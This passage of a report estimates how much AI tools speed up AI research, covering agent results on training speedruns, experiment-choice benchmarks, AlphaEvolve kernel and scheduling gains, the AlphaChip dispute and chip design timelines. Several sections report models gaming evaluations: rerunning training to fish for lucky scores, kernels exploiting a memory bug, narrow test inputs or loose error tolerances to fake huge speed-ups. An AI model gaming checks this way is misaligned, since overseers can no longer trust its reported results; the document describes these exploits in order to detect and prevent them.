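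In July 2026 METR also compared the costs of agents and people. It estimated from interviews with contributors that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then let agents work on a record from March, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found a speed-up of about 1.5%. On these figures, agents were more cost-effective than people only for spending up to about $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted around 60% of that speed-up and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Several stronger models have come out since.

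Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a bigger attempt by an AI company. The attempt used a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. Over two weeks, two agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 GPU-hours. The better agent's entry needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. The agents relied heavily on ideas that people were publishing at the time, and they made no progress when the company required every idea to be new.

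Prime Intellect's later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, tested 18 models in 153 runs, this time without internet access. Some runs lasted more than a week. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, 82% of the way to the latest human claim of 2,600. GPT-5.5, one of the two models in the first experiment, closed only 8% of the gap. It had less time than before, but the drop suggests that its earlier result depended heavily on other people's entries. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

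The models mostly found the same ideas but differed in how well they ran experiments. The weaker ones gave up on an idea after a single failed run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. The stronger ones repeated experiments with borderline results and went back to rejected ideas after the training program had changed.

### Choosing experiments well

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding, using eight new research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test only describes experiments and reads the reports, while the same coding agent writes and runs the code in every attempt. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. At least two human experts tried each task with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt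 on each task became the standard.

The main result is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = compute the expert needed ÷ compute the model needed for the same score.

If a model takes 20 hours to match the expert's result from 40 hours of work, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

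Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final scores, regardless of compute, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The models' ability to reach a good result quickly is improving much faster than their ability to reach results that experts cannot.

With such rapid doubling, a small lag between two countries could matter a lot. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, so Opus 5.5 gets about 2.7 times as much out of each hour of experiments as Opus 4.8 did. But a defector with only Opus 4.8 could let its human experts choose the experiments instead, which limits the leader's advantage to a factor of 2.3.

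Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the models' entries for novelty. It found many recombinations of known methods and some modifications, but no inventions. The experts' entries contained no inventions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, ran a more open-ended test for the research group Epoch AI. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new post-training method, then compared the results with a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol apparently reused older methods and achieved 15% of the paper's gain, after adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of it. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also failed to match it, so carrying out the idea was difficult as well as coming up with it.

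### Spotting a false gain

A search that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look good by luck. Two runs of the same training program give slightly different scores, because each starts from different random numbers. If 700 changes have no effect, the luckiest will still look about three standard deviations better than average, and a search that keeps every apparent improvement will keep it.

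Rerunning the winning setup with new random numbers can show whether its gain was luck. When METR did this in the speedrun, all the progress by two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the average of eight runs beats the target by a set margin, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Agents can also exploit noise knowingly. In Owen and Bye's test, both models reran nearly identical training until the score went up, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

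A weak baseline is harder to notice, because the gain is real. If nobody has tuned the original program, almost any search will improve it, but a company that tunes its models carefully would gain much less. The old method should therefore get as many trials as the new one, and random search should be one of the methods compared. Li and Talwalkar's result came from such a comparison. Prime Intellect's agents sometimes made the opposite error, rejecting a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate to suit it.

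Tuning to the test set is another common problem. Each time a search uses a test score, its choices fit that test's questions a little more closely. ASI-Arch's smaller gains on new tests look like a mild case of this. Jaffe and Sherburn guard against it by showing the model one score while it works and reporting another, measured on hidden data, as the final result.

Code errors can still leak the hidden data. *RankEvolve* (Yan, 2026) lists such leaks among the mistakes that can silently ruin an automated experiment. In its tests, the best single coding agent carried out 46% of changes correctly. Having different agents check each other's work raised this to 62%, but about one change in ten still had a serious hidden defect.

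A real gain may also disappear on a bigger model or a different chip. *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (Lekavicius, Komurcu and colleagues, 2026) applied a loop like Karpathy's to finding solar panels in images, with one hour of training per experiment. All three searches beat their starting points, but the changes did not carry over to other hardware. A search with a fixed time limit favors changes that suit the chip it runs on.

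Some discoveries made on small models also work on large ones. The speedrun's best-known invention, an optimiser called Muon, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other ideas help only at scale, so a search on small models would reject them. The only sure way to check whether a gain holds is to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, which uses some of the compute the search was meant to save.

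Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 passes most of these checks. The final score uses hidden data, and the experts had the same budget. The weak point is that every task is small enough to fit on one chip and has a quick, clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but a similar one would leave Opus 5.5 at about 1.1. That estimate is probably too low, since the experts it is compared with could see the scores.

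A leader with such a model might therefore get between 1.1 and 2.3 times as much from its experiment compute as a defector that relies on human experts. It is unclear whether a tool-only agreement would allow the model. Proposing an experiment for a person to run is a narrow enough job, but so far only general-purpose models do it this well. Without them, the leader would have only classical tuners, which the defector also has.

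## Measuring what automated kernel design adds

Search tools can reduce the number of experiments a lab needs. Kernels are the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, and faster ones make each remaining experiment cheaper. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that well-optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

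Two kernels for the same operation can differ a lot in speed, mostly because of how they move data. A chip can often calculate faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. An engineer can cut a large matrix multiplication into tiles that fit in the small, fast memory next to the calculating units, or fuse several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't go back to main memory. The best choice depends on the chip, the size of the matrices and the operations around them. According to *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a test from the chip company Nvidia, one frontier model may need dozens of specialised kernels, and each new generation of chips has features that old kernels don't use.

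Kernel design suits AI because a computer can check the result by running the old and new kernels on the same inputs, comparing the outputs and timing both. This usually takes minutes, whereas testing a new architecture means training a model.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe in detail. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function. The system then repeats four steps:

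1. It picks a program from its store of earlier attempts and puts it in a prompt, together with a few other attempts and their scores.

2. A language model proposes an edit, in the form of lines to remove and lines to put in their place. In 2025 a small, fast model produced many ideas and a larger one added occasional better ones.

3. The system runs the edited program and scores it, starting with cheap tests that weed out faulty programs early.

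4. The program and its score go into the store. The store keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, so the search doesn't spend all its time polishing one idea.

AlphaEvolve works much like a narrow tool with general-purpose models inside, because a person chooses the problem and decides what to do with the answer. When Novikov and colleagues ran it with only a small model on a mathematical problem, the results were clearly worse, so a treaty that allowed only weak models inside such tools would probably reduce the gain from them.

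In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe specific edits. They applied AlphaEvolve to a kind of encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it, using 100 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Within 24 hours it made one core operation 2.5 times as fast as the best human version. One edit handled eight passes of a loop together, so the chip loaded their shared numbers only once. Another split a large block of data in two, so the chip could load one half while working on the other. The most valuable edit removed a needless conversion between number formats and nearly halved the remaining time. Two other operations became only 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast as before.

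### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing tile sizes in an important matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, the company's main language model. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule using half of the matrix sizes that came up in real use, and Novikov and colleagues tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The rule changed only how the kernel divided up the work, so it could not make the multiplication wrong. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues say engineers would have needed several months, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

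AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% (the announcement says up to 32.5%), even though a compiler had already optimised the code. Human experts confirmed that the new version was correct for every possible input. The kernel was for running a finished model, so the speedup mainly saves money on serving users. It could also help training, since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a lot of output.

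AlphaEvolve also improved the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, any processors still idle go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a scoring formula a few lines long that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Google measured this after deploying the formula, which had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

If the 1% and the 0.7% apply to the same chips, Google gets about 1.7% more training out of them. That is worth a lot of money at Google's size. It would save about eight days in a 16-month race, even if progress depended only on computing power.

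In May 2026, Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it had found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that used to take people months. It had also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, one of Google's databases, writes to storage. The post gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

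Some outside customers gained much more than Google had. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the software company Schrödinger sped up its models of molecular forces about fourfold. Their programs had probably received less expert tuning than Gemini's. If so, a defector with mediocre software could gain more from such a tool than a leader whose engineers have already found most of the savings.

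### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

The gap between the two figures follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If a kernel takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

share of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/s).

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23). Since Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the run (0.01 ÷ 0.19). Cutting the kernel's running time to zero would therefore save only about 5% of the total training time.

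To save more, the tool has to improve other kernels as well. If every part of the run became 1.23 times as fast, the run would take 19% less time. The saving therefore depends largely on how much of a typical run can still be made faster.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured this on seven workloads. They counted kernels from expert-written libraries as already optimal and added up the time spent in kernels that AI might improve. For transformers, that was only 9% to 17% of the running time, with the lowest share in the largest model. They also had a frontier model, GPT-5.6, write kernels for 56 tasks, and it beat the fastest standard version on 22 of them, by a median factor of 1.235. Combining such results gives an estimated total saving of about 1% to 2.5% for transformers. For a recommendation system,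 where AI could improve up to 58% of the running time, the estimated saving was 8.6%.

Some of the remaining time is already close to a physical limit. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a model with nearly 15 billion weights, 18% of the time was spent updating those weights. Each update moves 88 gigabytes of data through memory, which should take about 59 milliseconds at the speed the chip can achieve. The measured time was 56 milliseconds, so a better kernel could make the updates almost no faster.

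The estimate for transformers may still be too low. Agarwal and colleagues assumed that nobody can improve the libraries' matrix multiplication, but AlphaEvolve achieved its 23% speedup on a matrix multiplication kernel that Google's experts had already tuned.

### Kernel benchmarks

Most public tests of AI kernel writing descend from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, February 2025). In each of its 250 tasks, a model sees a piece of a neural network written in PyTorch, a popular software library, and has to write a faster version. The main measure is the share of answers that are correct and speed up the original by more than a chosen factor.

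Early results were poor, partly because nobody had tried hard. METR removed 45 flawed tasks, added 14 harder ones and built an agent that made up to 300 attempts per task, often starting from its own faster attempts. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, the agent made the code 1.81 times as fast on average, compared with 1.05 times for the models in the original test combined. The work paid for itself once the improved code had run for about 27 hours on one chip. But the tasks started from plain PyTorch rather than expert code, and the agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, one of the best human-written kernels, to new requirements.

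Models now write correct kernels most of the time, so their measured speedup depends heavily on what the kernels are compared with. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, which had to write kernels without running them first. Under the usual rules, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced kernels that were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. After Zhang and colleagues switched on a standard PyTorch setting that uses the fastest part of the chip for matrix multiplication, and added hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88, making its kernels slower on average than PyTorch with that setting. On the two harder levels, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

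Agents that can run and revise their kernels do better. On 100 single-operation tasks, kernels from PyTorch's *KernelAgent* ran on average 1.56 times as fast as those from PyTorch's automatic optimiser. They reached 89% of the chip's theoretical limit, so even a perfect tool could make such a kernel only about 1.12 times as fast on the same chip. Lin and colleagues use a score where 0.5 means matching an existing baseline and 1.0 means reaching this limit. Their agent's median score was 0.73 on 235 problems taken from 124 AI models, so more complicated kernels still have some room for improvement.

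Entrants in a 2026 contest had to beat a stronger baseline, FlashInfer, which is a library of tuned kernels for running language models. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes an agent-made kernel that was 1.71 times as fast as the library's version, slightly ahead of the reported top score of 1.68 in the track for people working with agents. The team could not be listed among the prizewinners because of rules related to US export controls, which suggests that a country subject to those controls can also have first-rate kernel tools.

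Human help still improves the kernels. Another contest entry, *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), achieved speed-ups between 1.12 and 29.68 times on five kernels, but the versions that agents made alone were slower than those made with human help. In *D2K-Bench* (October 2026), design advice from experts raised five models' share of correct kernels on 26 tasks from 93.1% to 98.5% and their average performance score from 1.46 to 1.95. A state with good kernel engineers will therefore get better kernels from the same tool.

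### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

The largest speedup in this area comes from a test Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the tests that the original passed. Claude can change the whole program, not just its kernels. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

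Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the figure depends on how inefficient the original code is. The 31-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun has the same limitation, since experts have already spent years optimizing an AI company's main training program. The researcher in Anthropic's comparison would presumably achieve well over a fourfold speed-up with a few weeks to work on it.

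The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. In 11 months the speed-up went from a little below what a person could do in a working day to 13 times as much. A model like this should be most valuable to a state that has just written a new training program and needs it running well soon.

### How kernels exploit the scorer

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system whose kernels, it claimed, ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. Within days, a Twitter user undermined the claim by finding that some of the kernels had bypassed the correctness check, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reports. Sakana AI admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

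The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges the problem. On KernelBench, the company's improved system seemed to make code 3.13 times as fast on average, but this fell to 1.49 times without the flawed tasks. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Lange and colleagues built a stricter test that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures time in several ways. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, where the gains were smaller.

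METR had to throw out a suspiciously fast result that shows how a memory exploit can work. The test first runs the original program, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. The new kernel then requests memory for its own answer and happens to receive the same block. It can return the old contents without calculating anything and still pass the check. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simple fix, which is to keep the original answer's memory occupied until the check is over.

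Other kernels exploit the choice of test inputs. One of GPT-5.5's kernels was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero and leave the rest alone. All the usual test inputs were positive, so the kernel returned them unchanged and scored a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues caught this by flipping the signs of the inputs.

The tolerance for rounding errors can also be too loose. In one KernelBench task every correct output is about 0.0000025, but the test accepts errors of up to 0.01, so an answer of all zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found a kernel that filled in only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speed-up. They noticed because the chip could not physically have moved the data that fast. The test would have rejected this kernel if it had measured error relative to the size of the correct answer.

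Some kernels do no useful work. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks that produce such kernels, including calling the original library function and then running a custom kernel that only copies the result. A program that traces which code affects the output can catch many of these tricks, and a second AI model can look for the rest. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) addresses kernels that move their work outside what the timer measures. It runs each kernel inside a complete AI system, with the timer in a separate process, and checks that the whole model still gives accurate answers.

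These checks are necessary because the behaviour is common. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions to a benchmark for fast kernels as gaming the test. Google's figures are less exposed to this problem because the new tiling rule could not change the answers, experts verified the attention kernel, and the 0.7% comes from data centres in normal operation.

### How much a leader gains

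For a lab that already tunes its software well, kernel tools probably add a few percent to its compute. The best direct measurement is still Google's 1% gain from a single kernel. That result used models that are now far out of date, so today's total could be several times larger. A gain of 23% would require the tool to improve every part of the run as much as it improved that one kernel, which seems unlikely because many kernels are already near the chip's limit.

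The leader's edge over the defector is smaller still, because the defector can use free kernel libraries and has decent tools of its own. That edge could grow if the race forces both states onto unfamiliar chips, for example because an export ban cuts off the usual supply. Both would then need new kernels quickly, and a leader that can tune each one in days instead of months could have its chips running at full speed well before the defector.

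## Measuring what automated chip design adds

Kernel tools get more work out of the chips a state already has, while chip-design tools improve the next chips, which may take two or three years to reach data centres in large numbers.

### From architecture to factory

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding which calculating units the chip will have, how much memory sits beside them, and how data moves around. They then describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, which looks much like ordinary code. In verification, they check that the circuits do what the architects intended. In physical layout, they give every part a place on the silicon and connect the parts with wires. They then send the design to the factory that will make the chip, a step called tape-out.

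AI tools now help with all five stages, though few companies have published how much time they save. The best recent example is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run finished models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says AI helped engineers explore possible designs and shortened each round of design, measurement and verification. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports OpenAI's claim that AI also shrank the units for matrix multiplication by 10% and another set of calculating units by 8%.

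Coding agents can also write circuit descriptions. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) tested commercial agents together with software that converts an ordinary program into circuits. The most promising method was to have the software do the conversion and the agent refine the result. *CHIA* (2026) cites work by the Verkor team, which reports that an agent built an AI accelerator in 80 hours.

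*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites two verification products launched in February 2026, Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent and an agent toolkit for Siemens's Questa One. Layout tools have used machine learning for longer. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) names Cadence's Cerebrus and Synopsys's DSO.ai, which adjust the positions of parts and wires to improve speed, power and area. In manufacturing, Novikov and colleagues report that the chip company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, run several times as fast. Faster simulations help engineers plan the printing but don't make a factory's machines print faster.

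AlphaEvolve has also edited a TPU circuit. Google gave it the Verilog code for a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit used in matrix multiplication, and AlphaEvolve removed some bits that the circuit did not need. According to Novikov and colleagues, the new version had to pass verification that it still worked correctly before Google put it into an upcoming TPU. This check matters more for a chip than for a kernel, because a company can replace a faulty kernel within minutes but may have to manufacture a faulty chip again. Google gave no figure for the area or power saved.

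### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip, Google's layout tool, is the best-known AI system for chip design and the most disputed. It fits the definition of a narrow tool much better than AlphaEvolve or a coding agent does, because it only places blocks on a chip.

A chip contains large blocks, many of them memory, and up to millions of small cells that perform logic. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) treats placing the large blocks as a game. The board starts as an empty grid, and on each turn a neural network places one block on it. After the last block, a simpler program spreads out clusters of small cells, and the network receives a reward based on the finished layout. Reinforcement learning then makes moves that led to good layouts more likely.

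The reward is the negative of a cost:

cost = wire length + a × density + b × congestion.

Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how many wires must run through the same space. The weights a and b set how much each counts, and both were 0.5 in the tests described below. The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of connected parts and adding its width to its height. For connected parts at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

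These quantities are quick to calculate, but they only approximate what engineers care about. In particular, they don't measure whether signals will arrive on time, which engineers check later with commercial software.

AlphaChip can train on older blocks before it works on a new one. On Ariane, a public processor design, a network without this earlier training needed 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained network reached in six.

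### What Google claims

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months. CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* summarises a talk that gave more modest figures for the TPU v4. AlphaChip took 24 hours, compared with six to eight weeks for an engineer, and its layout had 3% shorter wires but 23 more violations of the factory's design rules.

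Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes the layouts in three later TPU generations as "superhuman" and says the chip company MediaTek has extended the method. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation.

They also describe a 2020 test in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each layout. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. This is Google's strongest evidence, but nobody outside Google can repeat the test because the blocks are secret.

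### The dispute over AlphaChip

Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the original paper for *Nature* and wrote an admiring introduction to it, then tried to reproduce its results. Google had released some of its code but not the TPU blocks, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) had to reconstruct missing parts for what became *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In most of their tests, human experts and simulated annealing both did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing is a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Communications of the ACM (2023) quoted two outside computer scientists who also faulted the evidence in the *Nature* paper.

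In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) made broader criticisms, drawing on this study and an unpublished one from inside Google. He argued that Mirhoseini and colleagues had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of annealing and left the practice time out of the six hours. He also said they had not disclosed that the program used starting positions from commercial software when it grouped the small cells. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, those positions improved key results by 7% to 10%. Markov suggested that Google might use AlphaChip on less critical blocks simply because companies like to use their own products.

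Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had tested a weakened version of their method. The team had not pre-trained it on other chips, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and in several cases had stopped training too early. The test chips also used much older manufacturing technology than the TPU. When Goldie and colleagues removed the starting positions on one TPU block, the wires came out slightly shorter. They called it absurd to think that Google would risk a multi-billion-dollar chip project to support a research paper.

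Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google study but did not disclose this in his critique, and that he works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. A Google committee had rejected that study because its data did not support its conclusions. A researcher whom Google had fired also alleged fraud in a lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a court declaration that the researcher had told a Google investigator he had no evidence for his suspicion. *Nature* investigated and decided in 2024 not to retract the paper, but published an addendum. Markov says the addendum leaves the main problems unresolved.

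Cheng and colleagues' November 2025 update answers most of the technical objections. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, gave it eight GPUs and 256 processes to collect training data, and trained it for twice as long as recommended. They also added 7-nanometre test chips. Compared with this version of AlphaChip, annealing achieved a lower cost-function value in six of nine cases and shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip had better timing in six. Human experts generally did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. Cadence's commercial tool had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.

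The results for one test, a four-core processor in older 45-nanometre technology, show how much the methods differ:

| Method | Computing used (CPU-hours) | Cost AlphaChip minimises | Wire length (Cadence = 1) | Total signal delay beyond target (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, practised | 21,507 | 0.97 | 1.43 | 1,486 |
| Simulated annealing | 896 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 3,013 |
| Cadence's tool | 2.64 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 356 |
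| Human expert | Under 12 hours of work | 1.26 | 1.12 | 322 |

The human expert's layout had the worst cost but the best timing, so a tool can get very good at minimising this cost without producing a better chip.

Goldie and colleagues would object that this example uses old technology. But annealing also beat AlphaChip on Google's public 7-nanometre design. Cheng and colleagues' AlphaChip runs on that design scored better than the reference result Google published, so it is hard to blame the loss on poor training.

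On public designs, then, the critics have the better evidence. AlphaChip may still work well at Google, which can train it on earlier versions of the same blocks, but outsiders can't check this. The question still seemed open in April 2026, when *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) favoured learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of using a fixed formula.

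The dispute matters less for the race than its bitterness might suggest. By Google's figures, AlphaChip saves an engineer six to eight weeks on a layout, but critics say commercial software does the job in minutes or hours. Cheng and colleagues have published their annealing code, so a defector would have a decent layout tool for free.

### Two years from design to data centre

Jalapeño shows how long the later stages take. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for this type of chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members. OpenAI attributes the speed partly to its AI models, and also to close work between its hardware and software engineers and to Broadcom's experience. Nobody has measured how long the same team would have taken without AI.

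The first design went to the factory in November 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI had been testing engineering samples for about three months, so the first chips had taken roughly six months to arrive. It had also sent the factory a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt. OpenAI planned to install the first systems by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase through 2027, with most of the chips coming at the end of that year, about 25 months after the first design went to the factory.

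Google's chips seem to take a similar amount of time. Goldie and colleagues date Trillium's tape-out to October 2022, and in November 2024 Trillium was still the latest TPU that Google had made public.

AI can speed up writing software for a new chip after it is manufactured, though this doesn't shorten the manufacturing itself. According to OpenAI, its engineers used its coding agent, Codex, to get three openly released models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months, although the original production plan had not included them. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

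A better design tool can get more computing out of each wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips, but it can't increase the number of wafers the factory can process. If the matrix units take up a third of a chip, making them 10% smaller frees about 3% of the chip's area for more calculating units. An entirely new design can gain far more. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems. But those systems were a generation older, and much of the gain probably comes from the new architecture and faster memory rather than from AI tools.

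Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) also notes that OpenAI did not design the chip for training, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. Jalapeño could free some of their chips for research, and could also generate the many outputs that reinforcement learning needs.

### Cutting design time in half

Suppose a chip takes three years from the start of design to large-scale use, with nine months of design and 27 months of manufacturing, testing, revision and installation. These numbers are close to Jalapeño's. A tool that halves the design time shortens the cycle to

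9/2 + 27 = 31.5 months.

That saves 4.5 months, or 12.5%. Even a tool that finished the design instantly would leave 27 months of other work, far more than the 16 months the leader had in the earlier example. If chips arrive in large numbers 25 months after tape-out, only those taped out at least nine months before the leader starts its program will arrive in time.

The tool matters more if the agreement lasts for years before anyone breaks it. If each generation of chips is twice as good as the last, and work on one starts when the previous one is finished, a state with the old three-year cycle improves its chips fourfold in six years. With a 31.5-month cycle, it completes about 2.29 generations in that time and improves its chips by a factor of 2^2.29 ≈ 4.9, so they end up about 22% better than under the old cycle.

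The real advantage would probably be smaller. Much of the improvement between chip generations comes from new manufacturing processes, and design tools can't make those arrive sooner. Companies also work on several generations at once. OpenAI was developing its second chip and planning a third before it had installed the first.

### Why the result is hard to copy

A stolen chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip, whereas a defector with the right chips can use a stolen faster kernel the same day. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures OpenAI's chip with its 3-nanometre process, so even OpenAI depends on another company's factory. A defector with only older factories would have to redo the layout and verification for its own process, and the resulting chip would be slower or less efficient.

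The leader benefits from this only if it has reliable access to advanced factories. If both states buy from the same foreign manufacturer, that company and its government can decide who gets the chips, regardless of which state has better design tools. With a secure supply, the leader could enter the race with somewhat better chips that the defector would need years to match.

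## Turning faster tasks into faster research

Each of the tools so far speeds up one part of AI research. How much they speed up research as a whole depends on how much work remains in the other parts, and on whether researchers can do more of the work that has become faster to make up for what is still scarce.

### Six phases of research

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, describes a computer scientist's tasks too vaguely to show which ones AI has taken over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list for AI companies, with over sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "run" phase includes watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping the service to users stable. Epoch AI used its own judgment to rate each task from 0, where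 AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human help.

AI has helped most with engineering. The researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) already expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four to build, two to run and one for each of the other phases. If an assistant makes building ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, so the project as a whole is only about 1.6 times as fast. Amdahl's law applies to the phases of research just as it does to kernels.

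A lab with many projects can start coding one while another is running. Its output is then limited by the phase that can handle the fewest experiments. Say a team can design 20 experiments a week and code 10, and has enough chips to run 12. An assistant that doubles the team's coding speed raises its output from 10 results a week to 12, and doubling coding speed again adds nothing because the chips can't run any more experiments.

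In practice, researchers would adapt. They could use the time they save on coding to choose experiments more carefully, or to shrink them so that more fit on the chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how well such adjustments work.

### Two production functions

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Let C be the amount of code researchers produce and N the amount of everything else they do, such as thinking, writing and talking to each other. Y is the value of their research. All three are multiples of their level before AI, so each starts at 1. The share of working time that went on coding before AI is β. The simplest common formula is called Cobb-Douglas:

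Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

If β is one half, doubling both inputs doubles the output, and doubling the code alone multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41. Each further doubling of the code adds another 41%, however little of the other work gets done. This is a strong assumption, equivalent to setting the elasticity of substitution to 1.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows other values:

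Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

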